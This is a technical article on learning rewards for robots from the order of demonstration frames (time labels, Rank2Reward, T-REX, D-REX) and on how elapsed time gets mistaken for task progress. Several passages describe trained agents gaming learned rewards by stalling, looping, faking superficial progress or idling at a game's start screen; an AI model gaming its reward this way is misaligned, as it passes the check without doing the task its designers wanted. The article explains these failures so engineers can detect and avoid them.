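# Learning rewards from the order of demonstrations, and when elapsed time is mistaken for task progress

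## What it means to learn a reward from the order of a demonstration

Reward learning from temporal order is a family of methods for teaching tasks to robots and other artificial agents. A person performs a task while a camera or the robot's own sensors record it. An algorithm treats later moments in the recording as closer to the goal and uses their order to train a model that scores new situations. The robot then practises the task with those scores as feedback, so nobody has to define success in code or grade the recording. But later moments are not always closer to the goal, because people pause, fumble and undo their own work. A robot trained on these scores can end up waiting, repeating itself or imitating the movements without accomplishing the task.

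### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, an agent (such as a robot arm or a program that plays a video game) observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that indicates how desirable the result was. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If the designer cares about something but leaves it out of the reward, training does not take it into account.

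A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Most algorithms discount this sum, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. As γ rises from 0 towards 1, the return goes from counting only the immediate reward to counting distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) shows that an agent collecting the same reward R at every step forever has a return of R/(1 − γ). With R = 1, the return is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. A small reward that an agent can keep collecting may therefore outweigh a larger one that it can collect only once.

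A demonstration is a recording of someone or something performing the task. In the textbook form that Santana describes, it is a sequence of states paired with the actions taken in them. People often record one by teleoperation, steering the robot directly. A video with no record of the actions is also a demonstration, and is much easier to collect. An algorithm can train a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, which is called behavioural cloning. Reward learning instead uses the demonstration to work out what the agent should be rewarded for, and the agent then finds its own actions by practice. This can be done from video alone.

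### Why engineers learn rewards instead of writing them

The traditional alternative is to write the reward by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives a typical example that combines the distance to the target with a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. Somebody has to write a new formula for each task, so the effort grows with the number of tasks a general-purpose robot takes on. The formula also needs quantities, such as the bowl's position, that are known exactly in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) calls writing rewards by hand tedious, especially for tasks whose subgoals must be completed in a strict order.

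Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a reward given only when the robot finishes a task doesn't show which of its actions moved the task forward, which changed nothing and which undid earlier work. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, since an untrained robot may never finish a long one by chance. Engineers would like a dense reward, which gives some guidance at every step.

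Inverse reinforcement learning, the classical method for inferring a reward from behaviour, assumes that the demonstrator acts more or less optimally and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour, but too many rewards would. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) point out a second problem in *Rank2Reward*, which is that a learned reward may fit the expert's behaviour well and still offer no guidance to an agent exploring far from it.

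Comparisons help with both problems. If one trajectory (the sequence of states an agent passes through) must score strictly higher than another, the reward can't be zero everywhere. A score that climbs steadily along a recording also gives a beginner a direction to move in. People can make these comparisons, but Brown and colleagues cite an earlier system for Atari games that needed thousands of human judgements during training. The timestamps of a recording provide comparisons without requiring any human judgements.

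### The temporal-order assumption

The temporal-order assumption is the premise that later means better. It comes in two forms, which make different demands on the data.

**Later frames within one recording are better.** Yang and colleagues state this form outright. They assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal trajectories make steady, monotonic progress towards the goal. They then draw pairs of frames from the same video, mark the later frame of each pair as the preferred one, and train a network u to agree. The network's scores enter a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which the probability of preferring one item is a logistic function of the difference in score:

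P(frame i preferred to frame j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

Training pushes u to increase over the course of the video. An even simpler method drops the pairs and trains the network to predict a frame's position in the video on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is a time label, t/T, which is the step number divided by the length of the recording. *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes this as the simplest way to capture temporal information, though its own method estimates the time between two frames. Whether trained on pairs or time labels, the network produces a progress score, Φ(s), a learned number meant to express how far the task has advanced in state s.

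**Trajectories from later in a learner's training are better.** Here the recording covers a learner's whole history. Brown and colleagues saved snapshots of a simulated robot's policy as it learned to walk or run, generated a trajectory from each, and in one experiment ranked the trajectories only by when the learner had produced them. This version of the assumption can hold even if the learner wanders within every attempt, as long as its attempts improve. An expert who repeats the same flawless performance satisfies the first form but not this one, because the later performances are no better than the earlier ones.

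*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers an observer who sees a learner's successive policies and tries to recover the reward that explains each update. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved limits on what an observer can infer from watching a learner. They first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then keep up with the learner's best action, in the simplest setting just by copying the learner's last action. But no algorithm can guarantee recovery of the reward itself, and for some learners the observer's average error never shrinks.

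The observer can recover the reward under stronger assumptions, namely that the learner's estimate of the reward converges to the truth, that the learner chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and that the observer knows the overall scale of the rewards. These theorems concern an observer who watches actions, whereas Brown and colleagues compare whole trajectories, so the theorems bear on the second form only indirectly. They still suggest some caution, because improvement on average, which is a weaker condition than every later attempt beating every earlier one, leaves much of the reward undetermined.

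Both forms are appealing because time labels need no annotator. Labelling every moment of a long task by hand is costly and subjective, and two annotators may well disagree about whether a half-turned screw is 40 or 60 per cent of the way in. Time labels work on any video of a successful performance, whoever or whatever performed it, and Yang and colleagues stress that such footage already exists in large quantities in computer-vision datasets and on the web. An algorithm can put the frames of a stranger's cooking video in order even though a robot cannot copy actions from it.

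According to Zhang and colleagues, the most common way to label progress without human annotation is to treat later frames of successful demonstrations as closer to completion, and methods built on this practice range from frame-ranking networks to large vision-language models. *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, trains a vision-language model on temporal labels, though it adds labels for whether progress rises, holds or falls within a recording.

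### A peg, a hole and a pause

An invented example shows the problem with time labels. A person steers a robot arm through a 100-step demonstration that ends with a peg in a hole. Halfway through, the person pauses, perhaps to check the camera view. The task state is the set of task conditions that hold at a given moment, regardless of how the arm has moved or how much time has passed. This example represents it as a single number from 0 to 1.

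| Steps | What happens | Task state | Time label t/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | The arm reaches for the peg and grasps it | rises from 0 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| 31–50 | The arm pauses, holding the peg | stays at 0.3 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| 51–80 | The arm carries the peg to a point above the hole | rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| 81–100 | The arm inserts the peg | rises from 0.8 to 1 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

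During the pause, the time label rises from 0.30 to 0.50 even though the arm makes no progress on the task. The twenty steps of waiting add as much to the label as the twenty steps of insertion. The carry adds only 0.30, although it advances the task by 0.5.

The label for a moment also depends on what happens afterwards. Without the pause, the recording would have 80 steps, and the grasp at step 30 would be labeled 30/80 = 0.375 instead of 0.30, even though the peg and gripper would be in the same position. Ranking pairs of frames avoids this distortion because it never divides by T, but it still ranks step 50 above step 31.

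A network trained on these labels inherits their error, but the form of the error depends on the network's input. The frames of the pause look nearly identical, so a network that receives one frame at a time and minimises squared error will predict the average of their labels, about 0.405, for all of them. The score then jumps by a tenth when the arm stops moving. A network that receives the whole video so far can make a worse error by counting frames. Neither kind of label can show that the task state has got worse. If the peg slips out of the gripper at step 60 and the operator has to fetch it again, step 61 still gets a higher label than step 60.

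Pauses like this one are common. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, collected human demonstrations of real peg insertion and found idling, sideways drift and overshooting. They observe that a later frame can be physically farther from success than an earlier one. Liang and colleagues criticise time labels for equating achievement with elapsed time, but accept that the two match in successful demonstrations. The peg recordings suggest that they can differ even in successful demonstrations, at least for tasks where a few millimetres decide the outcome.

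A policy that practises against a faulty score can go wrong in three ways.

*Stalling* means staying in a state that scores well instead of finishing the task. For example, a robot arm might carry a peg to the hole and hover there. Suppose that the reward at each step is the progress score, that γ is 0.99, and that the episode ends when the peg is in. Hovering forever at a score of 0.8 gives a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. The twenty steps of insertion give a reward of at most 1 each, for a return of less than 20, so the policy with the higher return never inserts the peg. The score of 0.8 is accurate here, so stalling can come from how an engineer turns a score into a reward as well as from bad labels. Time labels increase the risk of stalling by raising the score of any state in which a demonstrator happened to wait.

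*Looping* means repeating a cycle of states because part of the cycle earns a reward each time. If the robot gets a reward whenever its score goes up and no penalty when it goes down, it can keep earning rewards by carrying the peg to the hole, taking it back to the table, and carrying it to the hole again.

*Superficial progress* is behaviour that resembles advancing the task but does not produce the required effect. For example, the gripper closes just beside the peg, travels empty to the hole and presses down, while the peg stays on the table. In a video, the arm's motion looks much like the demonstration. Liang and colleagues cite tests on a real robot, by Tian and colleagues, in which learned reward models scored unsafe or only superficially task-like behaviour too highly, although human evaluators rejected it.

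To build such a system, an engineer first checks whether later states in the demonstrations are better than earlier ones. The engineer then chooses labels for whole trajectories or single frames and corrects them where elapsed time doesn't match task progress. The next steps are to test the learned score, convert it into a reward, and train a policy on that reward.

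## Checking whether later states in the demonstrations are better

The standard measure of how good a state is in reinforcement learning is its optimal value, V\*(s), the largest expected return that any policy can collect from that state onwards. The temporal-order assumption is true of a demonstration if V\* rises from each state to the next. A short calculation gives the conditions under which this happens, and an engineer can use them to decide what to look for in the recordings.

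### When value rises with time

Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The value of the present state is then the reward r for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V\*(now) = r + γV\*(next)

Rearranging this gives V\*(next) = (V\*(now) − r)/γ, which is larger than V\*(now) exactly when

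r < (1 − γ)V\*(now)

The right-hand side is the constant reward that would produce the return V\* if the agent collected it at every step forever. It is an average of the present and future rewards, with more weight on the nearer ones. Value rises at any step whose reward is below that average, because the rewards still to come are higher on average than the present one.

The same 100-step demonstration can therefore satisfy the assumption under one reward and violate it under another:

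| Steps left | Reward of 1 at the goal only, γ = 0.99 | Reward of 1 at every step, γ = 1 | Cost of 1 at every step, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 100 | −100 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 50 | −50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | −1 |

With a single reward at the goal, r is 0 until the last step, so value grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, or about 1 per cent here. This growth comes entirely from discounting. If γ were 1, every state on the path would have a value of 1, since each eventually leads to the goal. A reward of −1 per step also makes later states better. Without discounting, V\* is then minus the number of steps left, and dividing it by T and adding 1 gives the time label, t/T.

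With a positive reward at every step and no discounting, value falls over the demonstration. For example, if a robot earns a point for every second it keeps a sauce moving until a timer rings, the number of points it can still earn falls from the full total to almost none. Discounting doesn't make later states better here. With γ = 0.99, the value starts at about 63 and still falls, because the reward of 1 exceeds (1 − 0.99) × 63 = 0.63.

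Chance events can make a later state worse than an earlier one even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose a robot is carrying a peg, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is at the goal. With probability 0.9 the grip holds and the next state has a value of 0.95. With probability 0.1 the peg slips and the next state has a value of 0.5. The present value is 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.90, so the value rises if the grip holds and drops if the peg slips, even though carrying the peg was the best available action. Value still rises on average over many recordings, but it can drop within any one of them.

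If the demonstrator is suboptimal, the equation for V\*(next) becomes an upper bound: V\*(next) ≤ (V\*(now) − r)/γ. With a single reward at the goal and γ = 0.99, no action can raise the value by more than about 1 per cent. A pause leaves the value unchanged, and one bad action can remove most of it.

### The positive-reward assumption in Rank2Reward

In Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues train a network to put video frames in order, and they give a formal reason to expect later frames to have higher value. Their Assumption 1 is that the true reward is greater than some positive number ε in every state. They take this to suggest that the value functions of optimal policies increase monotonically in a setting with a finite number of steps and a discount factor.

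The inference fails because a reward of 1 at every step satisfies the assumption, yet makes value fall from start to finish in a task of fixed length, with or without discounting. Positive rewards make it harder for value to rise, since the condition above sets an upper limit on r.

The conclusion holds if "value" means the reward accumulated since the start, because each positive reward increases the total. This reading fits the paper's informal description of progress along a trajectory. But accumulated reward depends on the history as well as the state. A robot that takes longer to reach the hole accumulates more reward than one that goes straight there, so this reading has the same problem with pauses.

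V\* itself can also rise under positive rewards if they never decrease along the path and the agent keeps collecting the highest reward after reaching the goal. For example, a robot might earn 0.01 per step on the way to a goal and 1 per step while it stays there. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 37 a hundred steps before the goal and 100 at the goal. Because the task never ends, making every reward negative by subtracting 2 would lower every value by 200 and leave their order unchanged.

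The error does not affect Rank2Reward's training procedure, which uses only the order of the frames, but it means that a positive reward is not evidence that later frames are better. For a task with a goal, that evidence has to come from a preference for finishing early and a demonstrator who acts close to optimally, and the only way to check the second condition is to look at the recordings.

### Pauses, slips and retries

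Selecting the best demonstrations still leaves a good deal of wasted or harmful motion in them. An experiment by Wang, Tang and colleagues shows this, although it concerns copying demonstrations and not learning rewards from them. They compared two ways of cleaning their peg-insertion recordings before training a policy to copy them. Without cleaning, the policy succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Removing whole recordings that were successful but of low quality raised this to 66.7 per cent, and filtering individual steps raised it to 100 per cent.

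The amount of error in demonstrations varies greatly between datasets. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) published 3,156 recordings of a real robot, about 15.7 hours in total, and labelled the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Every recording ends in success. The 1,953 recordings of parcel handling contain 18 error intervals, which cover 461 frames, or about 0.08 per cent of the frames in which the task was under way. The 1,203 recordings of scanning and storing medicine bottles contain 400 error intervals, which cover 22,002 frames, or about 3.1 per cent. Part of the difference arises because, in some of the bottle recordings, a policy controls the robot and an operator steps in to correct it.

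Time labels can be unreliable even when the error rate is low, because the number of stages also varies between parcel recordings. A parcel that starts in the centre of the table needs no centring, and one whose label already faces up needs no flipping, so a recording has between two and four stages. A parcel that is ready for the final push may therefore have a time label near 0 in one recording and well above 0 in another, even though the operators made no mistakes in either.

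The dataset also includes footage from before the robot starts and after it finishes. This footage makes up about 24 per cent of all frames, based on the counts that Wang, Niu and colleagues report. A time label computed over the whole file rises even during this footage. Trimming the recordings removes this error, which is probably the easiest one to fix.

Retries need more careful judgement. *Event2Reward* bases its rules for annotating them on the task state rather than on motion. A failed attempt to grasp an object is not a loss of progress unless the gripper had been holding the object. Waiting does not automatically count as a stall if the task requires it. While glue sets, for example, the task progresses as time passes, so the time label should rise.

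Cloth is a harder material because a robot can easily undo its own work. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments. In one recording, the robot smooths the garment, then a grasp slips and the wrinkles return, while the time label keeps rising. To estimate how often the task state gets worse, the team averaged the time labels of similar-looking frames from other recordings. By this estimate, progress drops noticeably over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4 per cent of frames. There is no ground truth to compare this with, and the figure depends on the assumption that frames that look alike show equally advanced work.

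The same estimate has a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time over whole recordings, partly because the method limits how far it can move any label. A high correlation with time can therefore coexist with frequent, brief drops in the estimate. For example, in the invented peg recording, only 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs of steps (less than 4 per cent) lie entirely within the 20-step pause, but the pause takes up a fifth of the individual steps. A reward computed from the change between neighbouring frames will be affected by the error about five times as often as a comparison of randomly chosen frames.

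### Necessary retreats and alternative orders

A robot sometimes has to move backwards to complete a task. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system that learns a short reward program from five demonstrations. The program scores the relative positions of the gripper and the objects. FLORA's design assumes that progress never decreases along the best path, and the paper describes where that assumption fails. When a peg jams during insertion, the robot has to pull it partway out before trying again at a corrected angle.

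FLORA uses potential-based shaping to reward the robot for changes in its score Φ, adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the task reward. If the jammed peg scores 0.8, the withdrawn peg scores 0.6 and γ is 0.99, withdrawing in one step reduces the reward by 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.21. FLORA also gives a bonus for reaching new milestones, but the robot reaches none while backing out. Xu and colleagues conclude that the combined signal discourages the best recovery. Their own theorem shows that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, so the harm should be that the recovery is harder to discover during training, not that it is a bad choice for a fully trained policy.

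Calculating V\* shows more exactly where the score is wrong. Suppose a peg poised above the hole is 15 steps from success, and a jammed peg is 25 steps away because the robot needs ten steps to withdraw it. With a single reward at the goal and γ = 0.99, the poised peg has a value of 0.87 and the jammed peg 0.79. So value falls as the peg jams and rises as the robot pulls it out. The order of the frames disagrees with value only during the jam, while a score based on the peg's depth disagrees both times. Someone inspecting the recordings therefore can't simply mark every backward movement as a fall in value.

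Xu and colleagues describe a related problem with tasks whose parts can come in any order, such as attaching four legs to a table. If all the demonstrations attach the legs in the same order, the other orders get lower learned scores, although they are just as good. The temporal-order assumption holds within each demonstration, but the demonstrations lack variety. If the demonstrators mixed their orders and each leg took about as long as the others, a table with any two legs attached would have a label near 0.5, and the network could learn that only the number of attached legs matters.

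### Repeated and symmetric motion

When a task repeats a motion, the same scene recurs with a different label each time. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, tested an extreme case. Their system, TempoWAM, has a small recurrent network that monitors a robot's progress and determines when the robot should plan again. The network receives the current camera view, the robot's upcoming actions, its own previous estimate, the instruction and the step index. The team trained it on time labels, which worked well enough on their ordinary tasks.

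For the test they chose one of these, a short and easy task called "take drinks". They appended a reversed copy of each demonstration to the original, so that the robot appears to complete the task and then undo it. Each frame's label is the fraction τ of the new sequence that has elapsed, so a frame labeled τ appears again with the label 1 − τ. For example, a frame labeled 0.2 appears again with the label 0.8.

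The team then trained the monitor on these sequences with the usual labelling rule. Its predictions had no visible structure and did not correlate with the labels. Ye and colleagues explain that each view now has two contradictory labels, so no function of the view alone can fit both. The best such a function could do is predict their average, 0.5, for every frame.

However, the monitor also had the step index, which in principle is enough to tell the first half from the second. Ye and colleagues infer from its failure that the monitor bases its estimates on the view rather than on counting steps, because a network that counted steps would have fitted the mirrored labels. This is reasonable evidence about this network, but it comes from one task and from training that failed altogether. In ordinary demonstrations, the view and the step index give consistent estimates of progress, and a network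 may rely on both.

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a system that did rely on elapsed time. They studied a simulated task in which a robot picks up a cube and places it on a target up to five times, then presses a button. The scene before the second pick looks much like the scene before the third, so the policy needs a memory. The memory they tested stores 32 frames, sampled evenly over the episode and stamped with the time.

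Zhang and An first tested how well elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions. The predictions were correct at 89 per cent of the steps in the first task, and at 80 per cent in a second task in which the robot carries the cube back and forth. This was about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. On regular demonstrations from two datasets of real robots under human control, the accuracy was above 92 per cent. These demonstrations contained almost no idle stretches, either because the operators kept moving or because somebody had trimmed the files.

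They then made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Successes in the cube-placing task fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes, and almost all the failures happened because the robot pressed the button too early. When they repeated the pauses but kept the paused frames out of the policy's memory, successes returned to within three episodes of the original level. The pauses themselves did no harm, so the policy must have been treating remembered time as task progress.

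This experiment tested a policy, not a learned reward, but it is relevant to inspecting data. Recordings without pauses satisfy the temporal-order assumption better than recordings with them. But if the data has no pauses, a model with access to the clock can't learn from it that waiting is different from working.

Ye and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that, in general, time labels are valid exactly when the sequence of views advances monotonically with the task and the view at each time is distinguishable from the view at every other time. A robot arm that overshoots the hole fails the first requirement because it isn't advancing the task, even though its views are easy to tell apart. A pause produces a run of identical views, which fails the second requirement, so the condition, read strictly, excludes any recording with a pause in it. The condition also applies to one recording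 at a time, so checking it would not reveal that the same parcel has different labels in two recordings.

For periodic tasks, Ye and colleagues suggest that future work could label each cycle separately from 0 to 1, or replace time with labels based on what is happening. Labelling by cycle would show how far a robot is through one wipe of a table, but not how many wipes remain.

### What order reveals by itself

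If we know nothing about the task, the order of events tells us mainly which changes are hard to undo. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a network to compute a number h for each state, using an objective that favoured increases in h along a trajectory and penalised large changes. If an environment moves from one state to another and back equally often, the increases and decreases cancel out, and the two states end up with the same h. If it moves only from the first state to the second, the second ends up with a higher h. The trajectories came from a policy that chose its actions at random, so that their order would reflect the environment and not anybody's intentions.

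One environment was a grid of 49 cells, some of which held vases that broke when the agent walked into them. The learned h stayed level while the agent wandered and rose by roughly the same amount each time it broke a vase, so the states with the most broken vases scored highest. Rewarding increases in h, on the principle that later states are better, would therefore reward the agent for breaking vases. Rahaman and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the task reward whenever h rises.

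Two other environments gave similar results. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall, a move that can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Mountain Car, the usual task is to drive out of a valley, but in a version with friction, h was highest when the car stood still at the bottom. Without friction, the car swung back and forth indefinitely and h was almost flat, because the method can learn only from one-way changes in the environment.

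*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, developed a similar idea by training a network to put pairs of events into chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, the sequence of actions between them is probably irreversible. The underlying statistic, precedence, is the share of joint appearances of states A and B in which A comes before B. As *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains, a value near 1 indicates that the agent can't get back from B to A, while a value near 0.5 means that there is no consistent order and the change is reversible.

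Precedence depends on who is acting. If a cook always adds salt before pepper, the pair will have a precedence of 1, even though the ingredients don't require that order. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point with kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi workshop, broken vases appear before whole ones, so h would be lower for the broken ones. They add that learning h from an expert's trajectories is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

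Frame order can work as a reward signal because a skilled demonstrator does things in an order that reflects something about their aim. But the recording also contains every other one-way change, and the labels do not distinguish these from the changes the demonstrator intended. Suppose that everyone who demonstrates scrubbing a pan also scratches it. The clean, scratched pan appears only at the end of the recordings, and training on frame order gives a network no basis for scoring a clean pan without scratches higher.

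Deciding whether to label earlier or later frames as better also takes information from outside the recording. In *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018), a robot starts from assembled blocks and moves outwards from there, and a model learns to predict the recorded trajectories in reverse. The method works because the researchers knew that the recordings start at the goal, so the earliest frames are the best ones. On a two-block assembly task, it did about as well as a method that had exact information about the goal.

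### A procedure for inspecting a dataset

An engineer can do the following with a random sample of recordings before computing any labels.

1. Write down the conditions that define success and the main steps towards it, without reference to time. Trim each recording to the period between the first useful action and completion. Set aside recordings that end in failure, because t/T would give their last frame a perfect score.

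2. Watch the sample and mark every stretch in which the task state holds still or gets worse, using rules like those in *Event2Reward* for retries and required waiting. Occasional pauses call for trimming or correction. Frequent falls, as in the cloth recordings, rule out uncorrected time labels, and they do so most clearly when the reward will depend on changes over a second or two.

3. Search each recording for the same view at widely separated times. If the views match but the amount of work remaining differs, as it does before the second and third picks of the cube, time labels are unusable for any model that scores one frame at a time. A model with a memory might manage, but only if somebody tests it with added pauses.

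4. Search for matching views in different recordings and compare their time labels. Zhao and colleagues found a close match in another recording for 98 per cent of their frames, so 150 recordings can be enough for this. If equally advanced states have very different labels, t/T is ruled out as a common scale. Ranking frames within each recording may still work.

5. Count the orders in which the demonstrators complete the subtasks. If the task allows several orders and the recordings show only one, collect more recordings before training, since no relabelling of the existing frames can supply the missing states.

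6. Compare the first and last frames for changes that nobody asked for, such as scratches, spills or a broken part. If these accompany success in every recording, frame order can't separate them from the goal. The engineer then needs recordings of success without the damage, or a separate penalty for it.

7. Look for anything in the model's input that tells the time. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state in the vase experiment, h rose steadily with the clock, although the jumps at each broken vase mostly remained visible. A timer in the camera's view could have the same effect, as could daylight fading over a long recording. Cover or crop out such cues, and leave the step index out of the input.

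## Ranking whole trajectories, and the preference for long episodes

After inspecting the recordings, an engineer can rank whole trajectories instead of labelling individual moments. A pause or a dropped object during a trajectory then does little harm, as long as the trajectory as a whole is ranked correctly. But a ranking doesn't indicate why one trajectory is better than another, and good attempts often differ from bad ones in length.

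### How T-REX learns from a ranking

Brown and colleagues call their method T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It takes a set of trajectories in order from worst to best, with no record of the actions, and trains a neural network to assign a reward r(s) to each state. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick two trajectories, a worse one A and a better one B.
2. Compute the reward of every state in each trajectory and add the rewards up, which gives the predicted returns R(A) and R(B).
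3. Use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference into a probability that B is better: P = σ(R(B) − R(A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, −log P. The loss is close to 0 when the network confidently ranks B higher, and it grows when the network ranks A higher.

The network never receives a target for a single state. It has to find rewards for the states whose sums reproduce the ranking.

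The Atari experiments used twelve trajectories, which give only 66 pairs. T-REX gets more pairs by cutting pieces out of the trajectories and comparing those. Each piece takes the rank of its trajectory, so some labels are wrong, since a poor attempt can contain a good stretch. The robot experiments used 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces, and most of the Atari experiments used 6,000 pairs of pieces between 50 and 100 observations long.

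The last stage trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r as the reward. The policy can outperform the demonstrations because the network has learned what separates better attempts from worse ones, and the policy can improve on the best attempts in the same ways. When the rankings came from true game scores, the policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

### Rankings from a learner's history

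Brown and colleagues tested whether the order in which a learner produced its trajectories could replace their true ranking. They used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. The trajectories came in stages of increasing quality. The table gives the distance each policy travelled. The last column shows the better result from BCO and GAIL, which imitate the demonstrations instead of learning from a ranking.

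| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time ranking | Better imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
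| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 |

The time ranking produced a policy better than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and better than the true ranking's policy in four. Brown and colleagues name Ant's second stage as the one case where an imitation method beat it, but GAIL was also slightly ahead on Hopper's third stage. The time ranking does not explain most of the failure on Ant, since the true ranking failed there too.

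A separate test on Hopper suggests why time rankings can work despite their errors. Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in a correct ranking and found that T-REX performed well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps are mild errors, however, because neighbouring trajectories tend to be of similar quality.

The time-ranking test had favourable conditions. The learner was training on the true reward, so its attempts were likely to improve, and the researchers used true returns to choose the trajectories for each stage. Every trajectory was 1,000 steps long and every piece was 50 steps long, so the network could not use length to predict the ranking. Brown and colleagues did not try time rankings on Atari games, where better players often survive longer.

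### The length confound

Suppose that the better trajectory in a pair lasts 200 steps and the worse one 100. A network that assigns a reward of 0.05 to every state predicts returns of 10 and 5. It therefore gives the correct ranking a probability of σ(10 − 5) ≈ 0.993, although it has learned nothing about the task. A policy that merely prolongs its episode to 1,000 steps then gets a return of 50, five times that of the better demonstration.

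Comparing pieces of equal length removes this incentive during training, because a constant added to every reward changes both sums by the same amount and cancels out. But the loss then leaves the constant undetermined, and its value can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can finish a task in 100 steps at a reward of 0.06 per step, or idle for 1,000 steps at −0.01 per step. Without discounting, finishing returns 6 and idling returns −10. Adding 0.05 to every reward doesn't change the loss for equal-length pieces, but it raises the return to 11 for finishing and 40 for idling.

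In the Atari experiments, T-REX passed the network's output through a sigmoid function before training the policy. This put every reward between 0 and 1, so each additional step added to the total. In Pong, the learned reward favoured longer games without a clear win or loss, even though the network had trained on equal-length pieces of the demonstrations.

The way T-REX chose these pieces introduced another cue related to time. After choosing a piece of the worse game, it chose a piece of the better game that started at the same time step or later. Brown and colleagues report that this worked better than choosing both pieces at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one, and that it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. But a reward that increased with elapsed time and depended on nothing else would also rank every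 such pair correctly, except for ties. The network isn't given the elapsed time, but in a game like Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the number of missing bricks is a rough substitute.

The driving game Enduro was an exception. Training on short pieces produced a policy that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games instead, keeping only one frame out of every few. This brings differences in length back into the comparison.

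### Ranking by injected noise

A learner's history isn't always available. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, create a ranking from a few unranked demonstrations instead. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces some of its actions with random ones. Trajectories with fewer random actions rank higher, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. The method assumes that the copied policy is clearly better than random behaviour, and that adding random actions makes it worse on average. The policy trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

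Noise can shorten a game as well as worsen play, so episode length can confound these rankings too. The learned reward often included a small positive amount for staying alive, and some agents stalled at a game's start screen, collecting it almost indefinitely. For each game, Brown and colleagues added four 500-step trajectories in which the player did nothing and ranked them below all the others. This taught the network to prefer action, but it requires knowing in advance that inaction is bad.

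They also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step, to test how much of D-REX's success a survival reward could explain.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

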